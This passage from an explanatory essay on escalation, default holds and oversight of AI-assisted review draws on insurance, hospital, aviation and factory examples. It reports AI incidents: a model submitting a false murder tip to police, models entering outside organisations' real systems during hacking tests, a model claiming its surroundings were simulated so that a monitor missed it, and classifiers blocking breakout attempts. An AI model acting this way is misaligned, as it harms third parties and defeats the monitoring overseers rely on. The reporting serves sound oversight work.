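At the earlier figures of $1,000 for a bad letter and $1 per hour of delay, sending a letter with a 5% chance of being bad costs $50 on average. Holding it from six in the evening until nine the next morning costs $15, so the insurer should hold it. Holding costs more than sending only if the letter waits more than 50 hours for a decision.

*T* includes only future waiting time. If the letter has already waited three days but the specialist will be back in an hour, holding it costs another $1. People often go by the past wait instead and send a letter because it has already waited so long.

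Under the formula, holding is better for most letters, payments and software changes, because delay usually does little harm and somebody can release the item later. Releasing is better when the item is a warning, or when the person waiting for it may come to serious harm.

| Item nobody has decided on | Harm from holding it | Harm from releasing it wrongly | Safer default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter that may wrongly refuse a claim | The customer waits. | The customer may accept the refusal and lose the money. | Hold |
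| A share order thousands of times the usual size | The trader may miss a good price. | Share prices fall across Europe. | Hold |
| A dangerous laboratory result with the ward code missing | The patient goes untreated. | Staff spend a few minutes finding the right ward. | Release, marked as incomplete |
| A flood warning based on an uncertain forecast | People may drown. | People leave home for nothing. | Release |
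| A possible gun on a school camera | The police may come too late. | Armed police confront a harmless student. | Neither is good |

In the case in the last row, the school should spend its money on making sure a trained person always looks at the image within a minute or two, as Kenwood's reviewers did.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a default hold for AI systems under test. If a classifier (software that sorts behaviour into categories) flags an attempt to break out of the testing environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The person doesn't have to hurry, because the action has already been blocked and Anthropic can run the test again. If the default were to let the action proceed, the person would have to respond to the alert before the AI completed it.

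A hold can do harm if nobody ends it. The homeowner with the burst pipe would have no money for the floor and no refusal to appeal. After a set time, the insurer should pass the case to a manager and tell the homeowner about the delay.

It can often release part of an item too. The insurer could pay the undisputed $3,000 for the homeowner's ceiling on the day it promised an answer, and include a pre-approved sentence saying that a decision on the floor will follow by Friday. The homeowner can then start repairing the ceiling while the insurer holds back the doubtful refusal.

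### Telling people outside the organisation

When a bad output has already reached someone outside the organization, that person needs to know too. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. The police learned on 7 October that the tip was false.

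The model had been working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but "did not rule out form submissions". The harm was small because the police website had marked the tip as spam and it never reached the detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

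The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delays in detection and reporting had different causes. According to the police statement, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and then took nine days to tell the police. Almost 90% of the delay therefore came before anyone at Anthropic knew of anything to escalate, and even an instant escalation procedure would have saved at most nine of the 81 days.

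Nine days may still be too long, and the delay might have mattered a great deal if the tip had reached a detective. Anthropic was investigating several cases at the time. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after it told the police, covers others that involved federal, state and local agencies. The company also briefed the White House and notified each agency. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic mentioned the coming publication when it contacted the police. All this takes time to prepare, but one sentence would have been enough for the police to disregard the tip, and Anthropic could have sent it before it understood why the model had submitted the tip.

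Other incidents at Anthropic show the same gap between an event and its discovery. Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations during tests of hacking ability earlier in the year. Anthropic first disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April. It did not begin reviewing transcripts until 23 July, but stopped all such tests that day. The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had left out some transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing files for an outside evaluator.

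### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

Two laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models, and Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems.

| Law | Kind of incident | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death | 15 days after discovery, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | In effect since January 2026 |
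| SB 53 | One that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery, to a suitable authority such as the police | In effect since January 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident in general | 15 days after the provider becomes aware of it | In practice, waits for the high-risk rules |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A death | 10 days after the provider becomes aware of it | The same |
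| AI Act, Article 73 | A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the provider becomes aware of it | The same |

The European deadlines are outer limits. A provider must report as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. It may send an incomplete report first and the rest later, so missing information is not a reason to wait. However, because the Act's high-risk rules have been postponed, Article 73 has little to apply to until December 2027.

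Neither law would have helped the Philadelphia police much. A false tip that hurt nobody almost certainly isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53, and the European rules don't cover an incident in Pennsylvania. Even when an incident qualifies, the general deadlines apply to reports to a public authority, which may not be the organisation that received the bad output.

Both laws also count the deadline from when the company learns of the incident. This is fair in that a company can't report what it doesn't know, but a company could meet a 15-day deadline for an incident that happened a year ago, and one that rarely looks for incidents would have few to report. Anthropic's nine days would have been well within such a limit, although the tip was 81 days old.

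The insurer can avoid this problem if its rules require staff to record when each bad letter went out, when somebody found the mistake and when the customer was told. If most of the delay comes before anyone finds the mistake, the insurer should read more of the letters it has already sent. If most comes afterwards, the insurer should look at who has to approve the message to the customer.

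## Whether reviewers escalate when the rules tell them to

Reviewers may fail to escalate even when they have a clear criterion, a named recipient and a phone number that somebody answers. Researchers have measured how often people break similar rules in hospitals, where staff must call an emergency team when a patient shows set warning signs, and on aircraft, where pilots must abandon a landing when the aircraft is outside set limits. In both settings, people broke the rule more often than they followed it.

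### Emergency teams and the calls nobody made

Hospital patients often show warning signs before their hearts stop. Traditionally, a nurse who noticed them told a junior doctor, who might then consult someone more senior, and this could take hours or even days. *Rapid response systems*, a review of the emergency teams that replaced this arrangement, describes nurses who recorded the signs but had neither the power nor the training to act on them.

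Ward staff can call a medical emergency team directly, without going through more senior staff first, as soon as a patient meets set criteria. The team's members have intensive-care or emergency skills. A Sydney hospital set up the first such team in 1989.

The MERIT study investigators (2005), in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, tested these teams in 23 Australian hospitals that didn't yet have one. After collecting data for two months, they randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before. The 12 hospitals spent four months teaching staff when and how to call the team, using lectures, videotapes and booklets. They also put the calling criteria on posters and attached a copy to every ID badge. For the next six months, the investigators counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

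Staff in the 12 hospitals with an emergency team called for emergency help 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the hospitals without one. But the rate of bad outcomes was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with a team and 5.86 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Although staff had the calling criteria on their badges, they called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

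The 70% may exaggerate the problem, because it leaves out patients who avoided intensive care thanks to a call. Suppose 100 patients meet the criteria and would all need intensive care without the team's help. Staff call the team for 50 of them, and it treats 30 well enough for them to stay on the ward. Of the 70 who go to intensive care, only 20, or 29%, had a call, although staff called for half of the original 100. The distortion in the trial was probably smaller, since unplanned admissions to intensive care were only about 10% lower in the hospitals with a team.

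Many of the patients without a call got help another way. The protocol for a later trial in children's hospitals, *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, notes that both groups of hospitals in MERIT referred about 90% of patients who met the criteria to intensive-care staff. Ward staff therefore seem to have escalated, but often by the route they already knew. We can't tell from these figures how much that delayed help.

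According to the same protocol, fewer than half of the patients who went urgently to intensive care had met the criteria, so staff who followed them perfectly would still have missed more than half. If staff called the team for 30% of the patients who met the criteria, the criteria prompted a call for fewer than 15 of every 100 urgent admissions.

The trial doesn't settle whether calling the team saves lives. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated*, think the most likely explanation for the result is that the trial was too small. The investigators had calculated that 18 hospitals would probably be enough to detect a 30% reduction in bad outcomes. But bad outcomes were rarer than expected and varied more between hospitals, and the investigators later estimated that they would have needed more than 100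 hospitals. Trial staff also didn't reinforce the training once the six months began.

Staff seem to call more when a hospital prepares for longer or has had its team for many years. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that spent 12 months preparing instead of four, and whose staff made 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients. Some of the difference from MERIT must come from the patients, who had all had major surgery and so were probably sicker than the average MERIT patient. Galhotra, DeVita and colleagues counted 1,942 calls in a year at a Pittsburgh hospital whose team was in its sixteenth year (*Mature rapid response system and potentially avoidable cardiopulmonary arrests in hospital*). That is about 57 per 1,000 admissions, more than six times the MERIT rate.

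### Martha's Rule

Martha's Rule gives patients and their families in English hospitals a way to escalate too. It is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021. If patients, relatives or staff think someone is getting worse and the ward isn't responding, they can ask a different team for an urgent review. Staff should also ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse.

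Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July. The latest detailed figures, in NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), cover the first 13,481 calls.

| Who called | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
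| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment, such as new tests or antibiotics. Together, these 2,504 calls make up 58% of the deterioration calls and 19% of all calls. The remaining deterioration calls ended in advice. Most of the 9,145 calls that were not about deterioration concerned communication problems or clinical matters such as delayed medication, which may still have been worth a call.

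Some Martha's Rule calls involved patients whose condition already required escalation under the ward's own rules. English hospitals use an early warning score that combines measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and staff must escalate when it gets too high. Between June 2025 and March 2026, NHS England recorded 439 deterioration calls in which the last score before the call was high enough to require escalation, and 82% of those calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. Either staff hadn't escalated before the call, or they had and the response wasn't good enough.

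In another 1,816 calls, the score was too low to trigger anything, but 69% of them still led to a transfer or a change in treatment. A relative who knows what the patient is normally like can notice things that the score doesn't measure.

These numbers are encouraging, but they have no comparison group. A patient whose treatment changed after a call might have got the same treatment an hour later without the call. The figures also leave out patients who deteriorated while nobody called, so we can't calculate a share like the 30% in MERIT. They don't measure whether the changes in treatment improved patients' outcomes.

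MERIT shows how a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell significantly in the two groups of hospitals combined between the first two months and the final six. A hospital that had introduced a team and looked only at its own record might well have credited the team with an improvement that was also happening elsewhere. A three-year national study of Martha's Rule began in July 2026.

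### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

Pilots have numerical criteria for when to abandon a landing. By a set height, often 1,000 feet above the airport, the aircraft should be on the right path, at about the right speed and descending at a suitable rate. Otherwise the approach is *unstable*, and airlines typically require a *go-around*, which means climbing away and either trying again or landing somewhere else. Unlike someone escalating a letter, pilots make this decision themselves and don't need permission, so if they fail to go around, an unhelpful recipient can't be the reason.

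About 4% of approaches are unstable, and pilots go around (abandon the landing) in only about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). At those rates, pilots continue about 38,800 of the 40,000 unstable approaches in every million.

The pilots mostly know the rule. A Flight Safety Foundation paper for an aviation safety group treats the problem as "intentional non-compliance", and the Foundation hired a consultancy to study the psychology behind it. Its slides, which ICAO published, call for crews who know the risks, managers who manage the policy, and a policy people believe in. A Foundation vice-president quoted by AIN (2017) also wanted engaged managers and realistic policies. If an airline's managers let nearly every unstable approach pass without comment, pilots can reasonably conclude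 that the airline isn't serious about the rule in its manual.

Experience also gives pilots a reason to continue, because landing after an unstable approach nearly always works. The Foundation's slides attribute 48% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, to unstable approaches. If that figure is comparable with the 4% of approaches that are unstable, an unstable approach is about 22 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion. But if there is one excursion per million landings overall, the risk after an unstable approach is about 12 in a million. A pilot who makes 10,000 landings in a career, 400 of them after unstable approaches, would then have about a one in 200 chance of running off the runway after one of those 400. Most such pilots would never have an excursion after an unstable approach, so their experience would suggest that continuing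 is safe.

The criteria may be too strict. Full compliance would mean going around on one approach in 25, more than 30 times as often as now. Go-arounds burn fuel and add traffic at busy airports, and Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* acknowledges that they have risks of their own. An aircraft that is slightly fast at 1,000 feet may well have slowed down by the time it reaches 500 feet. Pilots can tell that aircraft from one that is dangerously high and fast, and they will lose respect for a rule that treats the two alike.

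The factor of 22 is a good counterargument, since it suggests that the criteria do pick out risky approaches. Both arguments can be right, because a group of approaches can be risky on average and still contain thousands of harmless ones. An airline could treat the limits at 1,000 feet as a warning and make the go-around compulsory only if the approach is still unstable lower down. The NASA paper *Development of Possible Go-Around Criteria for Transport Aircraft* examined alternative criteria.

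Changing the rule won't prevent every excursion. A Foundation study covering 16 years, summarised in Aviation Week's *Checklist*, estimated that a go-around could have prevented 83% of excursions. But just over half of all excursions followed a fully stable approach, with problems arising only during the landing. Obeying the rule about unstable approaches could therefore have prevented 48% at most. Preventing the rest of the 83% would have required pilots to abandon landings that had looked fine until the last few seconds.

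An insurer whose reviewers ignore a criterion also needs to find out whether the reviewers or the criterion is wrong. It shouldn't relax the criterion merely because nobody follows it, which would repeat NASA's mistake with the shuttle's seals. Instead, the claims specialist can read 300 letters that met the criterion but that reviewers sent without escalating. If ten are wrong, the error rate is about 3%, well above the 1% at which escalating becomes worthwhile on the earlier figures, and the reviewers should have followed the rule. If none are wrong, the true rate is probably below 1%, and the insurer can drop or narrow the criterion.

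### Physicians with a failing AI

Nurses and pilots can usually see the sign that is supposed to make them act, but someone checking an AI's output may have no such sign until they work out for themselves that the AI is wrong. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested how well physicians work this out when an AI gets steadily worse.

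In one study, 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing. In fact, the researchers had set its answers by hand so that it was correct on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

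Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half had to listen and give their own answer first, which they could revise after seeing the AI's. Answering first is a common recommendation for reducing automation bias, because people who have already made up their minds should find it easier to disagree with the machine.

The participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first ten recordings and 58% in the last ten. In the last ten, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right in the end, about the same as chance, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%. Yet the first group's initial answers were no less accurate at the end than at the beginning. They had worked out many of the answers correctly and then changed them to match an AI that was wrong every time.

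Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it.

The participants never learned the right answers and could observe only how often the AI disagreed with them. A physician who is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI would disagree with it on about three of the first ten recordings, four of the next ten, five of the ten after that and eight of the last ten, when the AI was always wrong. The increase is gradual until the last ten, and each disagreement could just as well be the physician's mistake. The participants seem to have taken it that way, since their confidence in their own initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although Schlicker and colleagues describe this finding as tentative.

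The participants' changes also made the results worse in the first ten recordings, where the AI alone would have scored 90%. Their oversight neither improved on the AI when it worked nor protected patients when it failed, which are the two things a hospital would want from it.

The experiment was small, and 18 of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants couldn't examine a patient or ask a colleague. The accuracy of real systems rarely falls to 0% within half an hour, and the researchers can't separate the effect of the wrong answers in the last ten recordings from that of the mismatched pictures. Participants had no way to report a suspected fault, so the study measures whether people notice a fault, which they must do before reporting it, but not whether they would escalate it.

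### What stops people, and what has helped

Missed escalations are hardest to prevent with rules when the reviewer doesn't notice the error, and experience only partly protects against this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

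Asking people to decide first failed in the heart-sound experiment, but telling them how the AI had done on similar earlier cases has worked better. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance. Giving people its overall accuracy, which is the usual practice and is what the physicians got, didn't improve their decisions. Giving them its record on similar cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. For the homeowner's letter, a reviewer who read "the AI got 60% of refusals on policies with add-ons wrong last month" would have a much better reason to open the file than one who read "the AI is 92% accurate".

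Having reviewers answer first may still be worthwhile because it gives the organisation a record of how often they disagree with the AI before it influences them. One physician can't conclude much from four disagreements in ten recordings, but a hospital that saw the rate rise from 26% to 44% across thousands of recordings would know that something had changed. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers are better placed than individual physicians to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor many cases at once.

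### Blame and rank

People who notice an error may keep quiet because speaking up is risky. A nurse who calls an emergency team at night implies that the patient's doctor has missed something, and if the patient turns out to be fine, colleagues will know who made the call. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch did speak up, and they had to argue against both their customer and their own managers.

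AI may make the imbalance worse. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who go against an AI's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who follows bad advice can cite the software's recommendation in their defense. If courts do behave this way, a cautious doctor who is unsure has a reason to agree with the AI. An insurer's reviewer has a similar reason if their manager asks for an explanation only after an override.

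MERIT is the best test of a remedy for the problem of rank, because it gave ward staff a team they could call without going up through the hierarchy. Calls nearly tripled, very likely because of the new system, since investigators assigned hospitals at random. The system also included a lot of training, so the trial can't show how much of the increase came from letting staff bypass the hierarchy. The remedy was far from complete, since staff still made no call for many eligible patients.

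Martha's Rule goes further by sending the concern to a team that isn't treating the patient. Staff used it 1,937 times in 19 months, and most of those calls were about real deterioration. But they still use it rarely. In March 2026, staff at 216 reporting hospital sites made 156 calls, less than one per site. Staff have other ways to escalate, so the low number might mean that the usual routes work or that staff don't feel safe using this one. The planned evaluation should include asking staff which it is.

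The insurer can at least remove one source of blame by judging a reviewer's escalation on whether there was a trigger or a sensible written reason at the time, not on whether the letter turned out to be correct. The same standard has to apply to reviewers who send a letter without escalating, or they will learn that skipping escalation is safe as long as the letter happens to be correct.

### Workload

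Advisers in Polish job centres faced most of these obstacles at once. They could override the algorithm that sorted job seekers, but that authority meant little in practice. Agreeing with the algorithm took no effort, while an adviser who disagreed had to find time to build a case and might then have to defend it to a manager who didn't want to hear it.

The extra time per case is easy to underestimate. If writing up an escalation takes the insurer's reviewer ten minutes instead of the usual four, 20 escalations add two hours to the day. A reviewer with a daily target of 100 letters will miss the target by following the rule, so escalation can become rare even if no one forbids it.

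The Swedish breast-screening trial reduced radiologists' workload by having easy cases read fewer times. But the radiologists still referred almost the same share of examinations to a consensus meeting, so the trial doesn't show that people with less to read escalate more. To increase escalation, the insurer probably has to make escalating quicker. Software can fill in the question and attach the policy and the add-on, and the insurer can count an escalated letter as ten minutes of finished work toward the daily target.

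### False alarms and escalations that changed nothing

People trust alarms less after some prove false, and they can overcorrect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found some in which clinicians dismissed alerts, and others in which their trust collapsed after they saw the AI make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. An AI that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in its first ten cases, so most clinicians who would give up on it after one mistake will do so within those ten cases.

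The method in Wang's study could help here too, by showing reviewers how often similar flags have been right. A reviewer who has just dismissed six flags might reconsider dismissing the seventh after seeing that 14 of the last 20 flags of that kind were real. The study was about advice from an AI, not alarms, so the insurer would have to test the method on some reviewers and compare their decisions with those of the others. If the record shows that only one in 20 flags of some kind is real, it is better to fix the check that produces them.

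An escalation that changes nothing can be just as discouraging as a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer sends a doubtful letter to the specialist, waits two hours, and gets it back marked "fine". After a dozen of these, the reviewer sends the next doubtful letter out without escalating it. Yet on the earlier cost figures, a letter is worth escalating if it has more than a 1% chance of being bad, so reviewers who follow the rule correctly will often escalate letters that turn out to be good. Likewise, 42% of the deterioration calls under Martha's Rule ended without any change to the patient's care, but that doesn't mean it was wrong to make them.

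Some evidence from the Pittsburgh hospital suggests that people keep calling when they believe it helps. Chrysochoou and Gunn, who wrote from there, report that its physicians and nurses widely agree that the team saves lives. That belief could be a cause of the high call rate or a result of it. Either way, telling reviewers what happened after they escalated takes very little effort. A reply such as "The add-on does apply, so we're paying for the floor" gives the reviewer a reason to escalate the next case. Even "the add-on started after the leak, so the refusal stands" shows that the specialist looked.

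### Taking the decision away from the reviewer

Software can detect some triggers, so escalation doesn't depend on whether a reviewer notices them, has time to act or fears blame. It can check two of the insurer's criteria, whether the policy has an add-on and whether the letter refuses more than $1,000, and send every letter that meets either one to the specialist. The specialist then receives all of these letters instead of the few that reviewers used to pass on, so the insurer has to count them and staff the queue before it turns on automatic escalation.

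If the insurer prefers to leave the decision with reviewers, the software can count how many letters met each trigger and how many of those the reviewers escalated. A research team had to produce MERIT's 30% figure, but the insurer can get its own every evening, broken down by trigger and shift, and ask reviewers about a low figure while they still remember the letters.

Automatic escalation can't replace the reviewer's judgement. Most of the deterioration calls under Martha's Rule came when the patient's score was too low to trigger anything. That is a good reason to keep the line in the insurer's criteria that lets reviewers escalate for a reason nobody anticipated.

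## Measuring missed errors and stopping the whole system

Counting how often reviewers follow the triggers shows whether they obey the rules, but not how many bad letters still reach customers. The escalation rate doesn't show that either. Suppose the insurer's reviewers escalated 20 of every 100 flagged letters last month and 10 this month. The rate may have fallen because the AI improved and fewer drafts raise hard questions, or because the reviewers are tired and now dismiss letters they used to query.

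A low number of flags can also mean that nobody is recording them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that switched off blocking and logging on platforms where outside contractors worked with Anthropic's models. For eleven months, until April 2026, anyone counting flags from those platforms would have seen none. Anthropic later had an AI model review everything people had typed there, and the model marked 1,197 conversations as high-risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the 62 that came from neither, plus 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web doesn't mention anyone reading a sample of the conversations the model didn't mark, which would include any high-risk ones it missed.

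### Reading letters that nobody questioned

To find out how many bad letters get past every check, someone has to read letters that raised no flag. Suppose the claims specialist reads 15 of them a day, chosen at random, which takes an hour at four minutes each. After 20 working days, the specialist has read 300 letters and found no bad ones.

If a share *p* of all unflagged letters is bad, the probability that 300 random ones are all good is (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, and any higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so 1% is the 95% upper limit. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit. One per cent of the day's 1,900 unflagged letters is 19, so a month of perfect results is still compatible with 19 customers a day getting a wrong answer.

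The true number may be much lower, but proving it takes a lot of reading. To bring the limit down to two letters a day, the specialist would need to read 3,000 letters and find no bad ones, which would take 200 hours. If one letter in the original 300 is bad, the limit rises to about 30 a day. If the specialist finds no bad letters in the 300 but tends to overlook one bad letter in five, the limit is about 24 a day.

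Auditing dismissed flags finds bad letters much faster than auditing unflagged letters. On the figures assumed at the start, 36 flagged letters go out unchanged each day, and 16 of them are bad. If the specialist reads nine of the 36 each day, they will find four bad letters a day on average. If they read nine unflagged letters a day, they will find one bad letter about every two weeks. The insurer still needs both audits, because the unflagged letters include more bad ones in total (20 a day).

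The specialist can also read more of the letters that seem risky, but then has to adjust the result. Suppose 100 of the 1,900 unflagged letters each day refuse small amounts. Over the month, the specialist reads 160 small refusals and 140 other letters, and finds 16 bad letters, all among the small refusals. The estimate is then 10% of the 100 small refusals, or 10 bad letters a day, plus an unknown number among the other 1,800. That number could be as high as 38, because the specialist read only 140 letters of that kind. Applying the overall rate of 16 in 300 to all 1,900 letters would wrongly give about 100 bad letters a day.

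Random sampling works poorly for finding rare disasters. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for more cases like the four in which its models had got into outside systems. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A random sample of 300 transcripts would almost certainly have contained none of them.

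### Planted errors

An audit estimates how many bad letters go out, but it takes a long time to show how well a reviewer catches them. In Jarmak's example, 2% of items are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two defects. Missing one of them lowers the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%.

The insurer can get more data by planting letters with known faults among the flagged ones. If the reviewer catches 45 out of 50, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. The mail system has to recognise the planted letters and block them, so that any the reviewer misses are not sent.

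The 90% can be far too high if the planted faults are easier to catch than the real ones. Suppose 45 of the planted letters have an incorrect total and five contain a misread add-on. The reviewer catches 44 of the wrong totals but only one of the misread add-ons. If real faults are split evenly between the two kinds, the reviewer catches about 59% of them. Whoever invents the faults will tend to choose ones that are easy to invent, and can't include a fault that nobody at the insurer has thought of.

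Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted letters, for example because the customers' names sound made up. Even if they don't, they probably read more carefully when they find a fault in every third letter than when they find one a week. A test with many planted errors can therefore overstate how well they do on an ordinary day.

Real missed errors are better test material than invented ones. Anthropic ran its monitors on the transcripts of three of its incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event missed the worst incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Few people would have thought to plant that error in a test. But Anthropic built some of these monitors after it knew what had happened, so catching these incidents doesn't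 guarantee that they will catch the next one.

### How long decisions take and what they change

The time from flag to decision shows whether cases are getting stuck, provided that the insurer counts the ones still waiting. If the specialist decides eight cases in 20 minutes each and leaves two untouched for two days, the average for decided cases is still only 20 minutes. Very short times are also a bad sign. A reviewer who gets through 100 flagged letters in an hour spends an average of 36 seconds on each.

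The insurer should also record how often the specialist changes the outcome for an escalated letter. If this never happens, either the reviewers are escalating letters that don't need it or the specialist is approving everything. A very high share is also worrying because it suggests that reviewers escalate only obvious mistakes and send out the doubtful letters.

The share of escalated cases that the specialist changes is a poor target. Suppose reviewers escalate 20 letters a day and the specialist changes 10. After some training, they escalate 40 and the specialist changes 14. The share falls from 50% to 35%, but the 20 extra cases cost $200 at the earlier estimate and prevent four mistakes. If each mistake would have led to a bad letter going out, preventing them saves $4,000.

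With several measures, the insurer can work out why its escalation rate halved.

| Measure | If the AI improved | If the reviewers are tired |
|---|---|---|
| Bad letters among unflagged ones | Fewer | No change |
| Bad letters among dismissed flags | Fewer | More |
| Planted errors caught | No change | Fewer |
| Time spent on each flag | Little change | Probably less |
| Escalations that change the outcome | Could go either way | Probably a larger share |

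### From the faulty item to the faulty process

In one morning, the insurer's reviewer fixed eleven letters in which the AI had ignored an add-on. Someone also needed to ask why it kept making the same mistake.

The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-1520C, the 1986 standard for defective parts, required military contractors to have a Corrective Action Board in addition to the Material Review Board, which ruled on individual parts. The Corrective Action Board consisted of managers senior enough to correct the causes of defects anywhere in the company, and it could order other departments to investigate.

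It also had to make sure that someone periodically reviewed the decisions of the first reviewers and the Material Review Board, to see whether those decisions were effective and followed the rules. For the insurer, this would mean auditing dispositions and sending the results to people who can act on them. The board worked from summaries of defects, decisions, causes, costs and overdue corrections, which the contractor had to prepare at least quarterly.

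For each correction, the contractor recorded the underlying cause, who was responsible for fixing it, and the date or serial number from which the fix would take effect. The same defect counted as another *occurrence* if it appeared before that point, but as a *recurrence* if it appeared afterwards, because the correction had then failed. Boeing could have used this distinction during the ten years it kept revising its removal instruction.

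The standard also let contractors set *control limits*, the amount of variation beyond which they had to investigate. Suppose the reviewer finds an average of four letters a day that ignore an add-on. If these faults occur independently, the daily count has a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, which is two. A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, or ten letters in this case. By chance alone, the count would reach eleven on about one day in 350, so eleven in a morning should start an investigation.

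A control limit detects changes from the usual level but can't show whether that level is acceptable. If the AI had ignored four add-ons a day since its first week, the count would stay within the limit. The insurer therefore needs a separate maximum based on harm to customers.

Quarterly summaries would be far too slow for the insurer. It sends 120,000 letters in 60 working days, and at 36 bad letters a day, about 2,200 customers would get one before the board met. The standard also doesn't explicitly give the board or anyone else the power to halt production in the meantime.

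### Toyota's cord

Toyota gives that power to assembly-line workers. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes a company booklet that describes how "a worker anywhere on the assembly line" who notices something wrong can pull a rope or press a button. This lights a numbered lamp on an overhead board, called an *andon*, and a supervisor hurries to that station.

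After a worker pulls the cord, the line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed position, which marks the end of one complete job. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, puts the time available at 5 to 30 seconds. If the team leader and the worker solve the problem by then, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving. Otherwise, it stops. According to The Systems Thinker (2010), the problem then moves up through the managers and can eventually bring the plant manager to the spot.

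The line therefore stops by default if nobody comes. The second pull is the weak point, because a team leader in a hurry could cancel a stop without solving the problem, just as a reviewer can dismiss a correct flag. A plant could check for this by inspecting some of the cars for which a leader cancelled the stop.

Stopping at a fixed position also prevents new mistakes. Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon* explains that if the line could halt anywhere, it would interrupt other workers mid-task, which might lead to incorrect assembly. Similarly, halting an AI system while it is moving customer records between two databases could leave some records in both and others in neither. The system should finish the current batch first, unless the batch is causing the damage. Knight Capital's faulty software lost about $10 million a minute, so waiting for a convenient moment to stop it would have been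 a mistake.

One pull doesn't stop the whole factory. In the layout that Liker and Meier describe, the line consists of segments with small stocks of cars between them, at most about ten minutes' worth in total, so the next segment can keep working for a while.

These details explain how a plant can cope with frequent pulls. *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007) reports that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. If every pull had stopped the whole plant for 30 seconds, it would have lost nearly 17 hours a week.

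At Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, workers pulled the cord twice a week. Schifferes blames the low number on generations of mistrust between workers and managers. The plants may have differed in size and in how workers used the cord, but Ford is unlikely to have had only a thousandth of Toyota's problems.

### Anthropic's month-long freeze

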